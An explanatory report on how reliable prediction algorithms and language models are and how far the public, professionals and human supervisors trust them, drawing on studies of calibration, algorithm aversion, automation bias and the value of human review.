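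The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Exaggerating makes the average score worse. If a fraction *q* of similar claims are fraudulent and the tool states a probability *p* for each, its average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. On the Titanic data, an overcomplicated tree was right exactly as often as the simple one but had a worse Brier score, 0.150 against 0.139, because its probabilities were less trustworthy.

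All these figures can differ between groups of people. COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American courts use to predict reoffending, became the best-known example after the news organisation ProPublica analysed it. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) recounts ProPublica's finding that the tool was much more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Later analyses questioned ProPublica's conclusion about racial bias.

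When fraud rates differ between groups, a department can equalise a fraud tool's error rates or the share of its flags that are correct, but generally not both. Suppose that 1 percent of claims in one group are fraudulent and 10 percent in another, and that the tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Honest people in each group are then equally likely to face an investigation, but a flag is right 15 percent of the time in the first group and 67 percent in the second. Investigators who treat all flags alike are therefore too hard on the first group. Amsterdam had to make a choice of this kind between measures of fairness, and testing could not have settled it.

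### The case for statistics

A tool may be wrong about 85 percent of the people it flags and still be better than the usual alternative, a person reading files. Psychologists have compared the two for about a century.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the earliest comparisons of algorithmic and expert predictions. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners seeking parole in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each prisoner a point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. His predictions that a man would break parole were right 51 percent of the time, as were one psychiatrist's, while the other's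 were right 30 percent of the time. He was slightly more accurate than both at predicting who would keep parole. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas his method made a prediction for every prisoner.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in a 1954 book and concluded that statistical rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later reviewed studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. Clinical experience didn't close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, even though one would expect human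 judgement to help most in interviews.

Recht thinks the contest favours statistics almost by definition. If judges score predictions by their average success, and every case with the same recorded facts must get the same prediction, then the best prediction depends only on a statistic, namely how often the outcome occurred in such cases. But his proof concerns the best possible rule, which someone could calculate only after seeing all the outcomes. A real rule relies on old records, and nothing guarantees that it will beat an experienced clinician, so we still need the studies to find out whether it does.

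Meehl himself raised the objection that, even if a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, a person who knows he broke his leg this week will make a better prediction. He replied that if clinicians claim to spot such exceptions, someone should count how often they are right. This is a fair challenge, and a department could easily take it up by recording every case in which an official overrules the software.

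However, Meehl only compared ways of combining the same information to answer questions with a few possible answers, and he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Formulas may also have less of an advantage when people use a good method. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* reports that advocates of structured judgement, in which psychologists work from a list of proven risk factors, consider it just as accurate as a formula for assessing the risk of violence.

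### A trial with patients

Most of those studies compared predictions, so they don't show whether patients do better when a hospital uses an algorithm. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, comes closer to answering that question. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

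*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

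The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20 percent higher. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the screening met that criterion. But the interval includes zero difference, so the trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers.

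Sensitivity gives a stronger reason for optimism. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The improvement was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, so it is less of a concern that the extra detections were early growths that would never have harmed the patient. The radiologists also had less reading to do.

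This is very good evidence by the standards of the field, and few other algorithms have anything like it. But it covers only radiologists working with one software setup in Sweden, so it doesn't justify removing the radiologists. The analysis also didn't count deaths, which screening is ultimately meant to prevent.

### How a good score misleads

Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, divide the work of building a model into four steps and ask how each can fail:

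1. Analysts turn a goal in the world into a goal for a particular set of data.
2. They turn that into a mathematical problem.
3. They choose an algorithm to solve the problem.
4. They write or borrow code to run the algorithm.

Mistakes in the code can be embarrassing but are often the easiest to find. Broderick and colleagues describe a forecast of the 2020 American election that one of them helped to build for the *Economist*. The team published its code, then corrected the bugs and conceptual errors that outside readers found. Researchers study the choice of algorithm a great deal because they can check fairly objectively whether an algorithm solves a stated problem. It is harder to settle whether that was the right problem, and a test score can't help if the test contains the same mistake.

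The algorithm's target may be wrong. Broderick and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that had learned to detect surgical ink. Doctors mark skin that already worries them, so the ink predicted cancer very well in the stored photographs. The model would have scored well but been no use to a patient no doctor had yet examined. Amsterdam's welfare model had a similar weakness because it learned from caseworkers' opinions.

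Data can also leave people out, as the triage model's records left out new mothers. Sometimes a result depends on a few unusual cases. Broderick and colleagues report an analysis of small loans in seven countries in which removing less than 1 percent of the data was enough to change the estimated average benefit, even though the data came from seven randomised trials.

Conditions also change, so technology companies constantly retrain their models. But Recht points out that doctors may use the same risk score for decades, even though such scores can become ineffective within years. A tool that passed every test in 2016 might now be worse than nothing, and its certificate would not show the decline.

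Finally, a tool's decisions can bias the evidence used to judge it. In the example of the 100,000 claims, suppose the department investigates only flagged claims. It finds 900 frauds and never learns about the other 100, so in its records the tool appears to have caught every fraud. If the department retrains the tool on those records, the new version will be trained to treat claims like the missed ones as honest. The department could prevent this by also investigating a small random sample of unflagged claims. Some honest people would then be investigated only to check the tool, but it is hard to see how else anyone could measure what the tool misses.

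### Must a trustworthy algorithm explain itself?

Von Eschenbach argues that good results aren't enough for trust. He thinks that to trust someone, you need good reason to believe they are competent and would act on your behalf. He imagines a client who cares about climate change and whose broker earns him a good return by investing his money in coal. The broker was competent, but the client may still feel betrayed because he cared how she made the money. Von Eschenbach concludes that we can't judge anyone trustworthy without some insight into how and why they act.

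A deep learning model (one that uses many-layered neural networks) fails this test. Researchers built Deep Patient from the medical records of 700,000 people. It predicted diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than simpler algorithms, but the researchers didn't know how it reached its predictions. Von Eschenbach accepts that such a system may be more reliable than a doctor, but says we should at most rely on it, not trust it.

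The usual argument for trusting algorithms that nobody can explain is that medicine has never required explanations either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder, but they had evidence that patients got better. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describes a similar view, that signs of reliability such as verification and expert knowledge can justify believing an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow. The Institute adds that believing an output may not be enough to justify acting on it, depending on what is at stake.

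For a tool like the one in MASAI, the reply seems right. A woman whose scan goes to one radiologist instead of two has more reason to care about the trial than about how the tool makes its calculation. The broker is also a poor model for software, because software has no motives. Von Eschenbach partly recognises this, since he recommends that we build trust in the whole system of people and institutions around the AI. His question about motives then applies to the hospital, which can answer it.

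Algorithms differ from medicines in two ways, however. Aspirin does much the same thing in every hospital, while a model can fail when someone changes the camera. An explanation can give early warning of this, because an engineer who sees that a model is relying on ink doesn't have to wait for a trial to find the problem. Algorithms can also lead to accusations against people. A claimant who loses her benefit needs to know which fact to dispute, and knowing that the tool performs well on average doesn't help her do that. The law sometimes gives people a right to the reasons for a decision.

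Explanations can be wrong as well. Spiegelhalter describes how Addenbrooke's, a hospital in Cambridge, narrowly missed a three-star rating under a complicated official scoring system. Its chief executive blamed delayed discharges and cancelled operations. After a lot of work by hand, Spiegelhalter's team found a different reason. If the working hours of four more junior doctors out of 417 had met the rules, compliance would have rounded up to 95 percent, and the extra point would have carried through several layers of scores to earn the third star. The system used only rules, with no neural network, yet the chief executive's explanation missed the detail that decided the rating. Spiegelhalter therefore wants developers to test explanations on the people who will use them, as they would test the algorithm.

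### Language models

The fraud tool gives the same score whenever it receives the same data, but a language model's answer can also depend on how someone phrases the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and on rewordings checked to have the same meaning, with the random element in the models' answers turned off so that only the wording varied. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points. But for some models, the result for the original wording differed from the usual result across the rewordings on up to 23 percent of questions. The average hid these changes because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but what matters to a claimant is the individual answer.

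The most advanced models in that study, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent model families on ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas. Each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 prompts about what to protect first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain, and detected no reliable shift in four models' choices after rewording. But it compared overall rates, which can hide individual changes like those Faghih and colleagues found.

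Asking a model the same question several times doesn't show whether its answer depends on the wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026), which had models pick out important genes from experimental data, found that a prompt could produce very stable answers on repeated runs while a similar prompt produced different ones. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been legitimate. Irrelevant facts about people can also change a model's answer. In the study of moral dilemmas, when only demographic details changed, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in two of ten scenarios without extended reasoning and in one of ten with it. A benefits office should worry about this at least as much as about wording.

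Language models will also say how confident they are if asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is only more generated text, from a model that has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. That may be too sweeping, because some models do fairly well. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, stating about 98 percent confidence on average and being right about 82 percent of the time. A buyer also can't assume that the most accurate model is the best at judging its own answers, because this was not true among the 15 leading models that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *ConfidenceBench*.

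On hard problems, a model's stated confidence can far exceed its success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62 percent, and it succeeded about 10 percent of the time. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering "50 percent" every time. The test was somewhat biased against the model, because a model that picks the problems it rates as most solvable will tend to pick ones it has overestimated its chances on. But people choose tasks for AI in much the same way, by asking it whether it can do them.

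An organisation can correct a model's confidence scores by comparing them with how often the model is right on the organisation's own cases. If predictions scored at 98 percent are right 82 percent of the time, staff can read 98 as 82. They need to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier updates the model or the kind of case changes.

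## How far the public and professionals trust algorithms

People can ignore an algorithm that has passed every test or follow one that nobody has tested. What they say in surveys about trusting algorithms often differs from what they do in experiments where money depends on the answer.

### What the public says

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded the research. They asked "How willing are you to trust AI", defining trust as a willingness to rely on a system's output or share information with it. Overall, 46 percent were at least somewhat willing. The figure was 52 percent for AI in healthcare and 42 percent for AI in human resources, where it might help decide whom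 to hire.

Trust varied much more between countries than between uses of AI. In Nigeria, 79 percent were willing to trust AI, compared with 25 percent in Finland. The average was 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones, a gap that remained after the researchers allowed for age and education. But the survey was online, and half the participants had been to university, so the Nigerian figure probably describes Nigerians who are online better than Nigerians in general.

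A question about "AI" also leaves people to guess which kind is meant. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what kind came to mind first, 29 percent said chatbots, the most common answer. If someone is thinking of a chatbot, their answer tells us little about whether they trust credit scores.

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, avoids this problem by asking how beneficial and how concerning people found each of eight specific uses. Most people (86 percent) saw software that assesses cancer risk from a scan as beneficial, but only 47 percent said the same of software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The welfare software worried 59 percent, up from 44 percent two years earlier, although the two samples weren't fully comparable. Only 18 percent had heard of this use before,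 so most people were judging something they had just learned about.

Americans are even more pessimistic. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent a positive one. Two thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In a YouGov poll the same month (YouGov, 2026), 58 percent said they trusted AI little or not at all.

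### What people say they do

In the same Pew survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots, compared with 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. One in five used them for medical advice. Younger adults use AI more than older ones, but adults under 30 were the most likely to expect it to harm society.

Gillespie and colleagues found a similar split in the 17 countries they had also surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By 2024 the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52 to 43 percent, while the share of employees using it at work had risen from 54 to 67 percent. The researchers suggest people learned more about AI's limits by using it. Pressure may also explain some of the increase in use, since half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

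Someone who is sceptical of AI can still use it without relying on it, for example by having a chatbot draft an email and then checking every line. But about two thirds of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Evidently, many people say they are wary of AI but don't check its output.

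### Losing faith in a better forecaster

Researchers can observe reliance directly by having people bet on an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played admissions officers for a business school. They saw facts from real past students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

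The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the correct answers, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's predictions for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

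The model's predictions earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in the model dropped, whereas seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model, since earnings of $1.78 mean that it came within five percentiles less than a fifth of the time. Their mistake was to bet on a person who was even less accurate. The model's advantage was also small in this task, but it was much larger when participants predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. People's average error was then nearly twice the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made them less willing to rely on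 it. A replication with 1,036 participants gave the same result.

### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people can also favour algorithms. They asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then let them revise the guess after seeing advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from other people, and others that it came from an algorithm.

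The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

When participants guessed a weight in pounds and then received advice, they moved on average 45 percent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent if they thought it came from other people. For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move 45 percent of the way by changing the guess to 152. Participants also moved further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs (37 percent compared with 21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38 percent compared with 26). The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected participants to rely more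 on advice from other people.

Participants gave the advice too little weight under either label, so a weight of 45 percent does not show blind faith. People should generally move about halfway towards advice from one randomly chosen person, and this advice deserved more weight because it averaged hundreds of guesses.

### When each happens

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. The 2015 experiments show that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, but other researchers have cited these experiments as proof that people generally dislike algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups, who had not seen the model make mistakes, chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. Turning away after errors isn't universal either, since people in a study of logic problems that Logg and colleagues describe still preferred a computer's arguments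 after it had made mistakes.

People's trust in an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than a stranger's. Participants in the aversion studies were also more willing to bet on the model against someone else than against themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore probably overconfidence in one's own judgment.

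The type of task also matters, but exactly how is unclear. In earlier studies, people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and people imagining themselves as patients were more willing to follow a doctor's advice about an operation than a computer's. The attraction experiment doesn't fit the explanation that people reject algorithms in personal matters. Perhaps people think an algorithm can predict a stranger's taste but not their own. The medical result may also partly reflect the doctor's expertise, since the human advisers in Logg's experiments were not experts.

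Giving people some control can reduce their aversion to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found in three studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. That looks like an easy remedy, although people who forecast worse than the model may make some of its forecasts less accurate. But Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, mention an experiment in which letting people give feedback to an algorithmic system lowered their trust in it, perhaps because they noticed more of its errors.

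### Professionals

Expertise seems to make people less willing to take an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, with 301 lay people. The professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight, which hurt their accuracy. A 1986 study also found that people with more knowledge of a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

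Companies have shown similar reluctance. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that used them made fewer errors, though they may also have been better run in other ways. All this evidence predates today's language models, and a doctor who ignores a risk formula may be willing to consult a chatbot because it answers in sentences.

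Professionals may also care how others judge them. In one study that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. But mock jurors were harder on a radiologist who had missed something the AI had found. Doctors who don't trust the software could therefore avoid consulting it for fear of looking incompetent but, if they did see its answer, follow it for fear of a lawsuit.

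### Using a system and being subject to it

Participants in the aversion experiments chose between the model and another forecaster, and lost money if they chose badly. Some first saw how well the model had performed. Hardly anyone affected by a real algorithmic decision is in that position.

A radiologist may have had some say in her hospital's choice of software, but her patient almost certainly had none. The radiologist sees hundreds of results, learns from biopsies which warnings were right, and can disagree with the software. The patient sees only her own result, may not know that software was involved, and may have to find another hospital if she refuses it. If the software misses a tumour, the radiologist might face a lawsuit, while the patient has a cancer that may go untreated.

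The radiologist and the patient need different grounds for trust. The radiologist can base her trust on the software's record and learn when to rely on it. The patient has to judge the hospital, including whether it shares her goals. Dwork and Minow draw here on the political theorist Russell Hardin, who holds that I trust you because your interests partly include mine, in particular because you want our relationship to continue.

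A hospital usually wants its patients to get better. A benefits department has a duty to its claimants but also wants to save money, and claimants can't go to another department instead. An official may have good reason to trust the fraud model she uses, but that doesn't automatically give the claimant a reason to trust it.

Surveys of "trust in AI" often mix people's views as users of AI with their views as subjects of its decisions. Someone may be happy to use a chatbot but unhappy that an algorithm sets their credit score. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 40 percent of people had used a general-purpose language model, while 63 percent were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives.

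### Reasonable distrust

Dwork and Minow, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that distrust of AI has social causes as well as technical ones. People who have experienced discrimination or exploitation have reason to distrust a new system, especially one trained on records of how institutions treated them. Those records can be poor measures of what the institution wants to know. For example, a tool may use rearrest to measure reoffending, although arrests also depend on where the police look.

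Organisations can also change what a tool is for. Dwork and Minow describe tools that were meant to identify prisoners who would need extra support after release, but that officials then used to decide whom to release. A prisoner who had answered questions honestly in the hope of getting help would be right to feel betrayed. Dwork and Minow add that the people affected rarely help choose the data or get to question the result.

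The British survey fits this account. Black respondents were more concerned than the public about the state using AI to judge people. For welfare decisions, 71 percent were concerned, compared with 59 percent of the public. For facial recognition in policing, 57 percent were concerned, compared with 39 percent. The sample included only 198 Black respondents, so these figures are approximate, and the survey can't establish that past treatment caused the concern. But general suspicion of technology is a poor explanation, because 80 percent of Black respondents considered general-purpose language models beneficial, compared with 63 percent of the public.

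People on low incomes were also more likely to think the worries outweighed the benefits, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and digital skills. They are also the people most likely to need the welfare payments that such software helps to decide. Dwork and Minow call distrust corrosive because it undermines cooperation, but they also recognise that the vigilance it inspires can protect people from exploitation. A claimant who thinks the software may be wrong is more likely to appeal.

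### Is more trust a sensible aim?

Governments and companies usually want more trust because they want people to use more AI. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, told Parliament in January 2025 that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence". The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* argues that low trust slows the spread of systems that work well and benefit society. In a survey it reports, 38 percent of people named lack of trust as a barrier to adopting AI. Gillespie and colleagues likewise consider public trust central to lasting adoption, and people in their study who trusted AI more tended to use it more.

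Distrust of algorithms can harm people. A woman who avoids breast screening because the clinic uses AI could miss an early diagnosis. The people who distrusted the airline model and bet against it lost money because it forecast far better than they did.

More trust is a bad general aim, though. AI use at work rose between 2022 and 2024 while trust fell, so distrust isn't stopping adoption, though it may be slowing it. Employees who don't check AI's output need to trust it less. Reliance can also be increased without improving anything. In the weight-guessing experiment, people gave the same advice 50% more weight when it was described as algorithmic. That advice was excellent, but a company could put the same label on a bad guess.

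Some advocates of trust in AI also want the systems to deserve it. The Tony Blair Institute calls for systems worthy of trust, and *Public attitudes to data and AI*, from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, talks of earning it. This is close to O'Neill's view that trust should be well placed. But if officials measure success by the share of people who say they trust AI, a good advertising campaign would be enough. They would learn more by counting how many wrong decisions people get corrected.

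In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 72 percent of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65 percent said the same of procedures for appealing against its decisions. Dwork and Minow point to X-rays as a precedent. Public distrust led to demands for regulation, and people came to trust X-rays widely once there were rules, trained staff and safety standards. If officials had talked the public out of its distrust first, those safeguards might have taken longer.

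## Why human supervisors miss automated errors, and what helps

Organisations often respond to public distrust by promising that a person checks the computer's decisions. Human oversight means supervision by people who can understand, correct or stop an automated system. The protection it gives depends on how many mistakes those people notice, and there are good reasons to expect them to miss many.

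In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained most of the reasons human supervisors miss automated errors, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave the operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, including watching for the machine's failures.

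### Rare errors and drifting attention

Imagine an official who reviews recommendations from a tool that is wrong in 2 percent of cases. On average she reads 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one. Each check takes effort and nearly always finds nothing, so after a few weeks she starts to skim. Her skimming is partly reasonable, because anyone with limited time should look hardest where mistakes are likely, and she has learned that they are unlikely here.

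People who supervise a reliable but imperfect system become complacent about it or defer to it, which leaves them badly placed to step in when it fails. Researchers call this the control problem. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice doesn't cure it. In experiments, people generally detect more failures when the system fails more often, so improving a system can make its supervisors worse at catching its errors. The most dangerous systems are good enough to win people's trust but still fail often enough to need watching. With further improvement, errors may become so rare that complacency hardly matters, as with a car's automatic gearbox.

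Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Reading benefit claims is more varied than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to the official who reviews them. It fits the safety driver of a self-driving car much better.

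### Skills that fade

An operator who has spent months monitoring a machine may no longer be good at the work it does. Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal at a time when they have less. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

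A study of colonoscopies suggests that something similar may happen to doctors. Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

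The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but they couldn't rule out other differences. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could significantly affect how many adenomas doctors find. Only 19 doctors took part, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

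Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still practised without the software on some days, so it would be surprising if they had lost their skill in three months. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used detection software. A habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either could lead a doctor to miss an adenoma.

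The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software. Budzyń and colleagues themselves cite 20 randomised trials in which using AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Their findings therefore give hospitals little reason to abandon the software, but they do support checking how well doctors perform before a breakdown forces them to work without it.

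### Advice that frames the case

Someone who sees a recommendation before looking at the evidence may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

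Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The AI product was fictitious and made far more mistakes than a hospital would probably tolerate. A real product with fewer mistakes might give doctors even less reason to be suspicious.

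Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got accurate recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

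Doctors given accurate advice scored an average of 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

This shows that a course in critical evaluation didn't protect the doctors from bad advice. But the trial had no group without advice, and the accurate recommendations may have raised the first group's scores. We therefore can't tell whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

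### Pressure to agree

Reviewing 10,000 cases carefully, at ten minutes each, takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. A department that bought its tool to save money will be tempted to allow one minute per case instead. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. In one minute, an official can read the recommendation and perhaps a summary of the file, but she can't discover that the summary left something out.

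Overruling the tool is also a personal risk for the official, because the mistake is entirely hers if she rejects a good recommendation. If she approves a bad one, she can say that she followed the department's own system. Doctors who fear a lawsuit are under similar pressure.

Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty in asking operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If they disagree with it, it isn't obvious who is right. She called this checking an "impossible task", which is too strong when the person knows something the computer doesn't, such as a triage nurse who can see that a patient has just had a baby. But the phrase fits well when the person has only the same data as the computer and less time to consider it.

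### When review adds errors

Reviewers also sometimes overrule correct outputs, and these mistakes can outnumber the ones they fix. Suppose a tool decides 10,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 percent of the errors, or 60, and misses the other 140. She also wrongly reverses 1 percent of the 9,800 correct outputs, which adds 98 errors, so the final total is 238 instead of 200.

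The general condition is easy to derive. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly reverses. After review, the error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*)

Review helps if this is less than *e*. Subtracting the errors she missed from both sides leaves:

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Review helps only if she removes more errors than she adds. In the example, she removes 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 errors per output and adds 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, so review does harm. To break even, she would need to catch 49 percent of the errors or wrongly reverse only about 0.6 percent of the correct outputs.

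The same reviewer would be useful with a worse tool:

| Tool's errors in 10,000 cases | Corrected by reviewer | Added by reviewer | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |
| 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |

With these catch and reversal rates, she helps only if the tool is wrong more than about 3.2 percent of the time. The table probably overstates her performance with the better tools, because it uses the same 30 percent catch rate however rare errors are. If the control problem is real, she will catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves.

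Some errors do more harm than others, so counting them isn't enough to show whether human review is worthwhile. Correcting 60 errors and adding 98 is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about 1.6 times as much harm as each new one. A department that cares most about wrongful refusals could let its reviewers overturn only refusals. The reviewers then couldn't harm claimants, though they might approve some fraudulent claims.

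### People and AI together

In experiments, adding a person often makes the result worse than leaving the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. The paper compares their performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

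People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

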